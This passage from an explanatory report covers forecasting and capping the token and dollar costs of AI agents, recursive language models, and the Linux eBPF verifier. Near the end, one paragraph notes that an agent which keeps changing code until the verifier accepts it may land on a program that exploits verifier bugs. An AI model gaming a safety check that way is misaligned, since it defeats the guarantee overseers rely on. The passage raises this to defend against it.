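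The rule gives the same total however one divides the run. In the example, the combined segment has 14 calls and a *b* of 8,000 + 30,000 + 10 × 5,000 = 88,000. Reading the original 20,000 tokens 14 times uses 280,000 tokens, and adding *b* gives 368,000, which equals the sum of the two segments' totals, 88,000 and 280,000.

The rule is exact for calls that have already happened. For future calls, TokenCast has to predict the three numbers, and the rule shows how an error in each would affect the total. If the forecast for the first segment's growth is 1,000 tokens too low and ten calls follow, the total will be 10,000 too low. Missing a single call leaves out its whole context, which is 25,000 tokens at the start of the second segment. During training, TokenCast therefore gives more weight to errors in growth when many calls follow, and to errors in the number of calls when the context is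 long.

### Revising the forecast

TokenCast makes its forecasts with LightGBM, a standard program that fits many small decision trees to past data.

1. Before the run, it predicts the total from the description of the task.
2. When the agent's software has assembled a request, the length of the input is known, and TokenCast predicts the cost of that call. It updates this figure while the model is generating its reply.
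3. After the call, it counts the tokens used so far and predicts how many more the run will need. It makes this prediction in two ways. One model predicts the remainder directly. Others predict the next segment, the state in which it will leave the context, and the segment after that, and the rule above combines them.
4. A further model, trained on the errors of earlier forecasts, corrects the result. The forecast for the whole run is the number of tokens already used plus the predicted remainder.

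After a completed call, the most useful evidence for the forecast included the length of the last input, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of recent calls without progress. In one run, the forecast rose when a test failed and fell once the agent had found a workaround. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts for a run took about 33 milliseconds of computing time in total.

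Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested the system on 11,712 runs by six models, covering 240 tasks in software repair, general knowledge, long documents and question answering with a search tool. To keep the comparison fair, they never put runs of the same task in both the training and the test data.

### Before the run and during it

TokenCast's average error was 2.2 per cent larger than that of the best competing method for forecasts made before a run began, but 27.8 per cent smaller for forecasts made after each completed call. Both figures are averages over 24 combinations of model and task type, with TokenCast compared in each to the rival that did best there. This is a demanding standard, because an operator would have to choose one method without knowing which would do best.

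The table shows the average error, in tokens, for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified. TRAIL predicts the length of a single reply, and the researchers adapted it to whole tasks. The last row shows the error from always predicting the median of past runs.

| Method | Before the run | After each completed call |
|---|---|---|
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |
| The agent's own estimate | 152,000 | 126,000 |
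| TRAIL | 165,300 | 115,000 |
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |

Before the run, TokenCast's error was only a fifth smaller than the median's, which ignores the task. The typical run used 245,000 or 315,000 tokens, depending on the software around the model, so an error of 144,000 is large. The errors in the second column are smaller partly because less of the run remains to be predicted, which reduces the median's error too. But TokenCast's lead over the median also grew, from about 20 to 38 per cent, so the evidence from the run was useful.

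Some of its lead over the other four methods may be because none of them was built to revise a forecast for a whole task. Three were designed to predict a single reply, and the fourth, the agent's own estimate, was designed for use before a run.

TokenCast also gives a range that should contain the true figure 90 per cent of the time. In tests on repeated runs of the same tasks, the range it gave before a run averaged 752,500 tokens wide but contained the true total only 82 per cent of the time. The agents' own 90 per cent ranges contained it only 52.7 per cent of the time. After completed calls, TokenCast's range was about half as wide and contained the true figure 91.2 per cent of the time.

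Forecasts are harder for unfamiliar work. On a type of task missing from its training data, TokenCast's error after completed calls was 47 per cent larger than that of the agent's own estimate. With 20 tasks of the new type to learn from, its error was 15 per cent smaller than the agent's. A system that depends on past runs is therefore weakest on unforeseen problems, where agents most need to write new code.

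The experiments also switched off the shortening of long conversations, which Codex and other agents use in ordinary work, so TokenCast could not learn how the context suddenly shrinks. TokenCast also forecasts the number of tokens but not what operators pay for them, which depends on whether the tokens are cached. At the GPT-5 prices above, the 50,000 reread tokens in the example would cost about 6 cents as new input and less than 1 cent as cached input.

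### Using a forecast to stop a run

A forecast can save money if it identifies early a run that will exceed its budget. Suppose each run has a budget of 500,000 tokens, and one run would need 900,000 to finish. Without a forecast, the operator pays for all 500,000 tokens and gets nothing. If a forecast predicts after 150,000 tokens that the run will not finish within budget, the operator can stop it then and save 350,000 tokens. But a forecast that is too high can lead the operator to stop a run that would have finished.

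Ouyang and colleagues tested the idea on 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs from SWE-bench Verified. They replayed each one and calculated where it would have stopped under seven budgets. On average, TokenCast used 21.3 per cent fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end.

A run can reach the end of its record without solving the problem. Only about four in ten of GPT-5.4's runs on these tasks produced a correct repair, and the replay did not measure whether the runs it stopped were among them. It also could not show what an operator would have done after an early stop. If the agent starts again each time, the second attempt could use up the saving. The researchers leave testing these forecasts as a way to control live agents for future work.

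### An agent that made 15,000 paid calls

In September 2026, Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, published a case more extreme than any in either study. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises the case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in less than an hour. With no attacker involved, it ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted business transactions that were under way.

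Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail, which he also attributes to Mandiant. The agent's task was to resolve discrepancies in a financial-services company's ledger. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed, so it repeatedly tried to correct the record. Churchill's company runs its own agents and he argues for a particular remedy, so his account is less reliable than Mandiant's would be, but the two published versions are consistent.

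The figures work out to roughly $3 a call and more than four calls a second. That is fast for an agent that waits for each reply before acting, so several calls may have been running at once. Help Net Security does not name the services, and the bill may include more than language model calls.

A forecast based on earlier runs would probably have been far too low, because loops like this are rare and the records might not include one. Forecasts revised during the run would have risen quickly, but stopping the agent would have required a mechanism that acted on them.

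### Alerts, budgets and ceilings

An alert tells somebody that spending is unusual, but the agent keeps running until that person stops it. An agent that spends $50,000 an hour will spend about $8,300 more if the person takes ten minutes to respond. Churchill therefore argues that an alert is useless against such a fast loop. Alerts are more helpful when the loss builds up over days, provided the right person receives them. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports that the security company Forcepoint has warned that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents work.

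It is also hard to decide what counts as unusual token use. The previous edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) advises security teams to set alerts for sudden jumps in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may indicate an attack. In Ouyang and colleagues' software-repair runs, 99 per cent of GPT-5.4's tokens were input, so an alert threshold based on ordinary chat would trigger constantly for a coding agent that was working normally.

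When spending reaches the budget, some software only sends an alert, while other software blocks further use. Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each user, team and access key, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt an agent before its costs multiply.

A ceiling halts the agent, and Churchill recommends that the software check it before each paid action and refuse any call that would exceed it. This is straightforward for a call to a language model, because the software knows the length of the input once it has assembled the request and can set a maximum length for the output. Suppose the ceiling is $5 and the agent has spent $4.92. The next request has 40,000 input tokens and allows up to 4,000 output tokens. At GPT-5's prices, the input costs at most 5 cents and the output at most 4 cents. The total could reach $5.01, so the software refuses the call.

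Such a ceiling lets us prove a bound on the cost of a run without predicting what the agent will do. The proof assumes that every paid action goes through the check and that the maximum price of each is known in advance. The second assumption can fail when a service charges by the amount of data it processes, which may be unknown until it finishes. Simultaneous calls can also break the bound, because two calls can both pass the check when there is only enough money left for one. To prevent this, the software has to reserve each call's maximum price before the call starts and release the unused part afterwards.

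A $200 ceiling would have stopped the accounting agent after about 60 calls, or about 15 seconds at its average rate. Ouyang and colleagues capped each run in their experiments at two hours, 500 calls or 30 million tokens. The token cap is about a hundred times what a typical GPT-5.4 repair used, so it could stop a runaway agent but would not keep an ordinary run close to its forecast. A lower ceiling saves more on failed runs but also cuts off more of the expensive runs that would have succeeded. A ceiling on each run does not limit the total if the surrounding software keeps starting new runs, which is a reason to have budgets for teams and access keys as well.

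Churchill also argues that an agent should stop and ask for help when it meets an error it cannot resolve, but such errors are hard to recognise. In the LLM-in-Sandbox experiment's chemistry run, the model succeeded because it kept trying after its first library failed to load. A limit on consecutive calls without progress would let an agent keep trying for a while and still end a loop early. TokenCast already counts such calls for its forecasts.

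None of these spending limits restricts what the agent does with each call. According to Churchill, the accounting agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, so it could have damaged the ledger within its first few calls, long before reaching a $200 ceiling.

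## Programs that call the model again: recursive language models and a version with a proved bound

When generated code can call a language model, one line inside a loop may start thousands of paid calls, and the number depends on what the code does as it runs. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that works this way to handle very long inputs. Three months later, *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model-written code with a fixed program whose cost can be bounded in advance. Because the two systems do similar work, comparing them gives some idea of what an operator gives up for a proved bound.

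### How a recursive language model works

GPT-5 accepts up to 272,000 tokens at once, but its answers get worse well before an input reaches that length. A recursive language model therefore keeps the user's input out of the model's context. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening characters. The model then works in the usual agent loop, writing Python code that can print a passage, search for a word or cut the text into pieces. The code can also send a piece of text and a question to a language model and store the reply in another variable. After each round, only the code and a shortened version of its printed output go into the model's context. The run ends when the model marks a variable or a piece of text as its final answer.

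Suppose the input is a list of 3,000 quiz questions and the user asks how many are about places. The model can write a loop that sends the questions to a second model in groups of 100, asks it to label each one, and counts those labeled as being about places. Thirty calls cover the whole input, while the first model's context contains only the code and the count.

The recursion depth is the number of levels of such calls. At depth 0 the code cannot call a model. At depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, which answers directly. At depth 2 it can start another recursive language model, with its own Python session and calls.

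### Scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on four kinds of task, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for calls made from inside the code. The tasks were questions about code repositories (up to 4.2 million tokens), research questions about 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens), OOLONG questions that require labelling and counting nearly every line of a text (131,000 tokens), and an OOLONG variant that requires finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition (32,000 tokens). The table gives the scores from the paper's May 2026 revision, with the average cost of a run and its standard deviation.

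| | Code | Documents | OOLONG | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13 ± 0.07) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14 ± 0.02) | 0.1 ($0.16 ± 0.10) |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18 ± 0.56) | 88.0 ($0.44 ± 0.90) | 36.0 ($0.37 ± 0.42) | 43.9 ($0.69 ± 1.16) |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11 ± 0.10) | 91.3 ($0.99 ± 1.22) | 56.0 ($0.43 ± 0.85) | 58.0 ($0.33 ± 0.20) |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15 ± 0.30) | 92.0 ($0.55 ± 0.69) | 56.5 ($1.10 ± 3.25) | 65.5 ($0.33 ± 0.44) |
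| Depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15 ± 0.27) | 92.0 ($0.51 ± 0.54) | 58.0 ($0.51 ± 0.54) | 76.0 ($0.39 ± 0.32) |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they do not fit in its context. Much of the improvement came from storing the input outside the context, since depth 0 scored 88.0. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 once the researchers put the documents in a file. Calls to the model from inside the code mattered most for the pairs, where OpenCode scored only 4.8.

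Costs varied widely between runs. At depth 1, the median run cost less than the median direct call to GPT-5, but the average run cost more because a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. The spread was widest for OOLONG at depth 2, where the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. These figures imply that the most expensive run cost at least roughly $10.70, because the average of the squared costs, about 3.25² + 1.10² = 11.8, cannot exceed the average cost multiplied by the largest cost.

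The number of calls also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5 typically used around ten calls for a simple task. Qwen3-Coder made thousands for basic tasks, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to its instructions. Even with the warning, it wrote a function that made a separate call for each question in a list of 3,182. The answer was correct, and the run cost $0.38.

### Why the work need not shrink

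Recursive programs normally finish because each call receives a smaller problem than the one before, but a recursive language model doesn't have this rule. Its code may cut the input into ten parts and pass each one on, or pass on the whole input with the question reworded, and the next level may do the same. It may also repeat a call until two answers agree, which might never happen. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) likewise criticizes the design for not deriving its stopping rule from the structure of its steps.

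Context size limits the number of rounds. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's context is full after 136 rounds. But Zhang and colleagues point out that any round can launch arbitrarily many calls, and they leave "exploding sub-call costs" to future work.

A maximum depth does not limit the number of calls either. If a program starts 1,000 sessions and each makes 1,000 calls, it makes a million calls without going beyond depth 2. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a more extreme construction, in which a suitably built model with two levels can simulate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the model's context. Each inner call does part of the work and then asks the outer level to start another inner call. Since such a machine can run for a number of steps exponential in its memory, two levels can be enough for an enormous number of calls.

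In one of the pairs tasks, Qwen3-Coder had a complete list of pairs after its first step. It checked the list, generated it again several times with new calls on the same input, and then returned a different answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12, close to the model's average of $1.02 for these tasks, so such waste was probably not limited to the few most expensive runs.

Software can enforce limits on the open design. An early version of the researchers' library stopped after 30 rounds by default, according to its documentation, *Using the RLM Client*. DSPy, a toolkit for building programs around language models, has a version that by default allows 20 rounds and 50 model calls from inside the code. Each prompt in a batch counts as one call, according to DSPy's guide, *RLM*. A call over the limit returns an error to the model, which can then finish the job in plain Python. If the rounds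 run out, one last call extracts an answer from the record of the run. A run therefore makes at most 71 model calls, excluding retries, whatever code the model writes.

With the limit of 50 calls, Qwen3-Coder would have had to put about 64 of its 3,182 questions into each call. The limit would not stop a Python loop that makes no calls, so stopping one requires a separate time limit.

### A reproduction with deeper recursion

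*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment in March 2026 with two other models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. It compared direct answers with recursion depths of 1 and 2 on OOLONG and on the simple retrieval task of finding one fact hidden in a long text. The table shows the scores.

| | DeepSeek, retrieval | Kimi, retrieval | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
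| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's average time on the retrieval task rose from 3.6 seconds when it ran alone to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. But its token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2. In one OOLONG query at depth 2, DeepSeek spent 741.5 seconds labelling questions step by step and starting new calls to check answers it already had. It generated only 11,715 tokens, which would cost about 12 cents even at GPT-5's price for output. A token budget or a forecast of token use could easily miss a run this slow.

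These results come from a single run of 20 questions in each condition, so one question is worth five points and the difference between Kimi's 60 and 55 means little. DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 is misleading because Wang found that the model alone had worked out the answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format. The OOLONG texts had at most 65,536 tokens, and Kimi did better by reading them directly.

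Zhang and colleagues' later results suggest the effect of depth depends on the model. GPT-5 improved on the pairs with each extra level, but Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. The researchers attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to syntax errors, which do more damage when every level writes its own code. Newer models that make fewer syntax errors may therefore gain more from depth than those Wang tested.

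### A fixed program in place of generated code

Roy and colleagues also store the input outside the context, but their system does not let the model write code. It uses a fixed set of operations:

- SPLIT cuts a text into *k* consecutive pieces.
- PEEK extracts a passage by its position.
- MAP applies a function to every item in a list.
- FILTER keeps the items that pass a test.
- REDUCE combines a list into a single result.
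- CONCAT joins texts together.
- CROSS forms every pair of items from two lists.
- M sends a piece of text to the language model.

At the start, the model sees the length of the input and its first 500 characters, and chooses one of six task types from a menu, such as search, classification or summary. The software looks up the plan for that type. It then calculates *k* and a threshold τ, the length at which a piece is short enough for the model to read. From then on the software makes every decision about splitting and stopping. The core of the program has two cases, where |*P*| is the length of the text *P*:

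- If |*P*| ≤ τ, then solve(*P*) = M(*P*).
- Otherwise, solve(*P*) = REDUCE(⊕, MAP(solve, SPLIT(*P*, *k*))).

The symbol ⊕ stands for the task's rule for combining results, such as adding up counts.

Roy and colleagues write this program in the lambda calculus, a notation from the 1930s in which functions have no names and so cannot call themselves by name. They use the Y-combinator, a function for which Y *g* = *g*(Y *g*), to make recursion possible. It gives a function a copy of itself to call.

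The program stops because SPLIT always produces shorter texts, so the same function written in ordinary Python would also be guaranteed to stop. The Y-combinator does not provide this guarantee, since evaluating Y *g* leads back to Y *g* forever if *g* returns whatever it receives.

### The termination theorem

The theorem assumes that the model finishes on any input that fits in its context, and that every other operation always finishes and gives the same result for the same input. It also requires *k* to be at least 2 and τ to be no longer than the context. The proof follows a quantity called the rank:

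*r*(*P*) = ⌈log_*k*(|*P*| / τ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a text longer than τ, the rank is the number of times the program still has to split it.

1. If the rank is 0, the text is no longer than τ. The model reads it and finishes, by assumption.
2. If the rank is above 0, SPLIT makes *k* pieces, each about 1/*k* as long. Each piece therefore has a lower rank than the text it came from.
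3. The rank is a whole number and splitting ends at 0, so no chain of recursive calls can go on for ever.

If the original text has *n* tokens, the depth is *d* = ⌈log_*k*(*n* / τ)⌉. The bottom level has *k*^*d* pieces, and the program makes *k*^*d* + 1 model calls, including the choice from the menu.

For an input of 256,000 tokens, with *k* = 2 and τ = 32,000, the program cuts the input into halves of 128,000 tokens, then quarters of 64,000, then eighths of 32,000, while the rank falls from 3 to 0. The depth is 3, the model reads 8 pieces, and the whole run takes 9 calls. The halting problem does not rule out the proof, because the proof concerns one program with a known structure.

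The exact count does not apply to every plan. FILTER may discard some pieces, which saves calls. The plans for summaries and for multi-step searches also call the model to combine results. If each of the seven merges in the example needs one call, the total rises from 9 to 16. The inputs to these calls must also fit in the model's context, and they may not fit when the software joins several long replies.

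### The cost bound and the choice of split

Let C(τ) be the cost of one model call on a piece of length τ, and let C⊕(*k*) be the cost of combining *k* results. The total cost T(*n*) then satisfies this recurrence:

T(*n*) = *k* · T(*n*/*k*) + C⊕(*k*), with T(τ) = C(τ)

Applying it three times to the example gives T(256,000) = 8 · C(32,000) + 7 · C⊕(2). At the GPT-5 prices used earlier, reading 32,000 tokens costs 4 cents and writing a 1,000-token reply costs 1 cent. If combining the results only requires adding numbers, that step costs practically nothing, and the total is 40 cents plus a small amount for the menu.

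Roy and colleagues also give a formula that holds for any input length:

T(*n*) ≤ (*nk*/τ) · C(τ) + C⊕(*k*) · (*nk* − τ) / (τ(*k* − 1))

For the example, the formula gives 80 cents, twice the calculated cost. The formula also covers inputs just large enough to need another level. With 257,000 tokens, for instance, the depth is 4 and the program makes 16 calls on pieces of about 16,000 tokens, for a total of about 48 cents.

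The definition of C uses the *expected* length of the model's reply, so an unusually long reply could raise the cost above the bound. To get a bound that always holds, the operator has to cap the length of each reply and use that cap in the formula instead of the expected length.

Roy and colleagues then state that *k* = 2 minimises the cost when the cost of combining *k* results is proportional to *k*. But their proof minimises an upper bound on the cost, and a different *k* can minimise the actual cost. In the example, a single eight-way split also produces eight pieces of 32,000 tokens. Combining all eight results at once has a cost of 8 units, while combining them in pairs takes seven merges at 2 units each, or 14 units. The eight-way split therefore has the lower cost under their assumptions.

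Their planner doesn't follow the theorem either. It uses a square-root rule, which cuts 131,000 tokens into five pieces in their worked example. In one test, choosing *k*, the number of pieces, at random between 2 and 100 lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 31.5 per cent, and the researchers mention *k* = 2 as one of the bad choices. The termination theorem and the cost bound still hold, because they apply to any *k* of at least 2.

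### Accuracy and speed against the open version

Roy and colleagues compared their system with the open version on nine models and four tasks. Theirs was more accurate in 29 of the 36 comparisons and faster in all 36, by an average factor of 3.1 to 6.2 depending on the task. Its running times also varied less. Its slowest run took 4.3 times as long as its fastest, compared with 8.9 times for the open version.

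The weakest models gained the most from the fixed program. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 13.8 to 35.7 per cent, and its average time fell from 229 to 57 seconds. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, rose only from 55.3 to 57.9 per cent. On the three models that the researchers classed as strong, the two systems each won six of twelve comparisons. With a fixed program, a weak model doesn't have to write code that it would often get wrong, but this matters less for a model that codes well. All nine models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the fixed program's lead in accuracy may not carry over to current models.

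There are also reasons to treat the figures with caution. The published algorithm sends any input that fits in the model's context straight to the model. Five of the nine models had contexts of 128,000 tokens, and no input in three of the four tasks was longer than that, so on those tasks the algorithm should have scored about the same as direct calls to these models. The scores differ greatly, so the tested system seems to have differed from the published one. The scores on the retrieval task are also strangely low. No model alone scored above 35.2 per cent, although both of Wang's models scored 100 on a task of the same type.

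Roy and colleagues contrast a six-call run of their system, which cost $0.17 on a counting question, with a run of the open version that cost $1.12 and gave a wrong answer. The $1.12 run was Qwen3-Coder's on a different task, the pairs. Zhang and colleagues' example of the same kind of counting question cost $0.38 and gave the correct answer.

### What the proof leaves out

If the operator limits the length of replies, it is reasonable to assume that each model call finishes. But a call can still hang when the provider's service fails, so the software needs a timeout, and any retries add to the proved number of calls.

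A run that finishes within its bound can still give a wrong answer. If the model chooses the wrong task type from the menu, the software carries out the wrong plan in exactly the predicted number of calls. Fixing the task type as "classify" for one model on OOLONG lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 41.2 per cent.

A separate theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy, but the bound depends on probabilities that someone has to measure first. Suppose the model reads each piece correctly 95 per cent of the time, errors are independent, merging never fails and the answer requires every piece to be right. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.95^8, or 66 per cent, for the eight pieces in the example, and 19 per cent for an input four times as long, with 32 pieces. Roy and colleagues describe this decline as a power law, but under their formula it is exponential in the length of the input. Accuracy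 does not decline this way when the answer is in a single piece.

### Tasks that need the freedom

The open version did best on questions about code, where it won with four of the nine models. The fixed plan reads the pieces once and selects the best answer, but a model that writes its own code can divide a repository by function, follow a call from one file to another, and return to an earlier file using what it found in later ones.

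Free code can also be much cheaper when little of the input matters. In one of Zhang and colleagues' document tasks, GPT-5 had to find who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The question described the stew and the festival but named neither. GPT-5 guessed that the stew might be *dinengdeng*, a Filipino dish, and searched 8.3 million tokens for that name and for likely places. It found the right article and made three calls to read it and check the answer. The run cost about 8 cents, while reading everything with GPT-5-mini would have cost about $2.

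The fixed plan for multi-step searches saves money by checking only the first 500 characters of each document and discarding documents that seem irrelevant. It would lose an article that first mentioned the festival after that point. Roy and colleagues allow for new operations, and a keyword search would be easy to add, but something would still have to choose the keywords.

Splitting a text also does not help when each question depends on the answer to the previous one. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with such linked steps. The model solved 38.7 per cent alone, 50.6 per cent as a recursive language model, and 65.6 per cent as a recursive language model with advice on how to divide the work. On the mathematics problems, the recursive version without advice organised the work badly and scored 5.6 per cent, compared with 26.0 per cent for the model alone.

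Zhang and colleagues see training as the way to improve this. On the page for their library, PyPI's *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, they argue that leaving control to the model is flexible and should scale well with the right training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of such runs, and it then scored higher, made fewer mistakes and ran more than three times as fast. Such training can make resource-heavy runs rarer, but it does not limit how much a run can use, so an operator who leaves control to the model still has to cap its calls.

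## Proving a limit before the code runs: the Linux eBPF verifier

A bound is easier to prove when people design the program with the proof in mind, as Roy and colleagues did. The Linux kernel also has to handle programs that its developers did not design. Before it loads a small program called an eBPF program, the kernel's verifier tries to prove that the program will finish and will touch only the memory it may use. If the proof fails, the kernel does not load the program, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

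### Why the kernel is so strict

eBPF stands for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter". As *AgentSight* (2025) explains, it began as a way to filter network traffic and grew into a general-purpose virtual machine inside the kernel. Administrators use it to add functions to a running system. For instance, an eBPF program can inspect every arriving packet and drop those that belong to an attack. AgentSight itself uses eBPF to monitor AI agents, and other researchers use it to throttle agents' memory.

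When an ordinary program goes wrong, the kernel can usually stop it without harming the rest of the machine. But an eBPF program runs inside the kernel, where one bad write can crash the machine. *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (Corbet, 2018) adds that a program that never finishes lets attackers block the system. Stopping an eBPF program halfway is also risky, because it may hold a lock that other parts of the kernel are waiting for.

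### How the verifier checks a program

The verifier receives the program as a list of simple instructions. These work on a few registers, which are storage slots that each hold one number or memory address, and on a small area of memory called the stack. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes the analysis, which has these main parts:

1. **Exploring paths.** The verifier first checks the program's overall structure and rejects it if some instructions can never run. It then simulates the program from the first instruction. At a test that could go either way, it follows both paths.
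2. **Tracking values.** For each register, the verifier records whether it holds a number, a pointer to a particular kind of memory, or nothing yet. For a number it also keeps the smallest and largest possible values and any bits it can be sure of. A byte from a packet lies between 0 and 255, so 14 times that byte is at most 3,570. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the minimum becomes 9 on one path and the maximum becomes 8 on the other.
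3. **Checking memory access.** Every read and write must be allowed for all the values that the verifier considers possible. To read the thirteenth and fourteenth bytes of a packet, a program must first test that the packet has at least 14 bytes. Without that test the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet on the network is much longer.
4. **Discarding equivalent states.** Twenty tests in a row can produce more than a million paths. When the verifier reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state covers, it skips the rest of that path. Suppose two paths differ only in whether a register holds 0 or 1, and the next instruction overwrites that register. The verifier then needs to check the remaining instructions only once.

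The verifier also stops and rejects a program once it has processed a million instructions over all paths. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, massimiliano (2019), argued in *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel* that the verifier is itself a program and might in principle never finish. Another reader replied by quoting the kernel code that enforces the million-instruction limit. Users without administrator rights are also limited to programs of 4,096 instructions, according to *Did you know?* (2023).

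The verifier's cap of a million examined instructions also limits how long an accepted program can run, provided the program uses only ordinary instructions and loops. Each step of a real run corresponds to a combination of instruction and state that the verifier has examined. The run cannot reach the same combination twice, because the verifier skips a path only when it has already followed every path from the matching state to the end. So the run executes at most a million instructions, which takes about a millisecond at a billion per second. This excludes time spent in kernel functions that the program calls, since each call counts as one instruction however long it takes.

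### One loop that passes and one that fails

Until 2019 the verifier rejected every program that contained a loop. Programmers worked around this by having the compiler copy the loop body once for each repetition. This makes programs longer and works only if the number of repetitions is known in advance (eBPF Docs, *Loops in BPF*). A patch by Alexei Starovoitov (2019, *bpf: introduce bounded loops*) let the verifier simulate all the repetitions instead, and loops were allowed from Linux 5.3.

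The kernel's own tests, in TOMOYO Linux Cross Reference's *verifier_loops1.c*, include this loop:

1. Set R0 to 0.
2. Add 1 to R0.
3. If R0 is less than 4, go back to step 2.
4. Exit.

The verifier tracks the exact value of R0 throughout, so the test in step 3 never splits the path. R0 becomes 1, 2, 3 and then 4, and the loop ends. The verifier processes ten instructions and accepts the program.

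eBPF Docs gives an example that fails. A program scans the contents of a packet, with one repetition for each byte, and takes the length from a field in the packet itself. Nobody can know this length before the packet arrives. The field has 16 bits, so the verifier has to allow for any length up to 65,535. If each repetition takes 20 instructions, simulating the longest case takes 1.3 million, which is over the ceiling.

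The programmer can fix this by adding a line that replaces any length above 100 with 100. The verifier then has to simulate only a few thousand instructions, and the program passes. But the program no longer examines anything after the hundredth byte. That is often good enough, though an attacker who knew about the limit could put something after that byte and the program would miss it.

The verifier catches some endless loops directly, because they return to exactly the same state. Others never repeat a state, such as one of the kernel's tests, which adds 1 to a register for ever. The verifier rejects that test only after reaching the ceiling, with the message that the program is too large. A loop that would finish after ten million repetitions gets the same message. The verifier avoids the halting problem by rejecting any program that it can't show will finish, so it doesn't need to tell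 these two loops apart.

For longer loops, programmers can use the kernel function `bpf_loop`, available since Linux 5.17. The program supplies the loop body, and the kernel repeats it up to about 8 million times. LWN explains that the verifier can immediately establish that such a loop will end, because the program does not control the count. Two nested loops at the maximum would make 70 trillion repetitions, which would take almost 20 hours at a billion per second, although LWN expected the limit on stack depth to prevent nested loops from running almost forever. Proving that a program will end therefore does not ensure that it ends within a practical time.

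### What the proof costs programmers

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports of rejected programs from forums, code repositories and the kernel's tests, and reproduced 235 of the rejections on a recent kernel. The program had a bug in 191 cases. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the fault lay with the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). These figures do not measure how often the verifier is wrong in everyday use, since people mostly report the cases that puzzle them.

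In one of the 44 cases, a program calculated a header's position in one of two ways, depending on the packet type, and then correctly checked that the header lay inside the packet. The compiler merged the two calculations in a way that made the verifier treat the result as a plain number instead of a pointer. The program's logic was right, but the programmer had to change how the compiler translated the code.

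The verifier's error messages don't help much. Zheng, Ji and colleagues found that the most common one had nine different causes. The message shows where the verifier stopped, but the mistake is often many instructions earlier. Large projects put up with this. *Did you know?* reports that Cilium, a widely used networking system, regularly adjusts its code to satisfy the verifier.

*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) shows that making the verifier smarter is hard. The verifier still simulates ordinary loops one repetition at a time. Zingerman's experimental version handles a loop that counts from 0 to 1,000 by giving the counter the whole range from 0 to 999 at once. Adding 1 changes the range to 1 to 1,000, which contains nothing that needs a new check, so the verifier visits the loop twice instead of a thousand times.

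Zingerman tested this version on 6,705 programs, 382 of which needed more than 10,000 instructions of analysis. For 89 of those 382, the analysis fell by more than half. But 38 programs that the existing verifier accepts now failed. Five reached the ceiling of a million instructions, and the other 33 failed early in the analysis, for reasons Zingerman had not yet investigated. An operator who upgraded to this version could find that a program that had worked for years no longer loaded.

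### Bugs in the verifier

The verifier's proofs can be wrong if the verifier itself has bugs. When Starovoitov proposed bounded loops, another kernel developer, Andrii Nakryiko, warned in the discussion *bpf: bounded loops and other features* (2019) that the verifier had become so complex that it was "very easy to miss issues". He suggested testing it with large numbers of random programs.

Errors in the range calculations are especially dangerous. If the verifier calculates that a number is at most 10 when it can be 1,000, it may approve a write far outside the permitted memory. In 2023 Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues published a method that translates this part of the verifier's source code into logical formulas and checks them automatically. They applied it to 16 versions of the kernel, found new bugs in older versions, and proved that the range calculations in the latest of them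 were sound.

In 2024, Hao Sun and Zhendong Su ran programs that the verifier had accepted, recorded the actual values, and had the verifier check whether its own ranges included them. A value outside the range reveals a bug. Within a month they found 15 new bugs, two of which an attacker could have used to gain control of the machine.

These bugs matter more when an agent writes the code. A human programmer seldom hits a verifier flaw by accident, but an agent that keeps changing its program until the verifier accepts it is searching for anything that passes, which can include a program the verifier should have rejected. An operator can reduce the risk by testing accepted programs in a virtual machine first.

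### Language models as authors of kernel code

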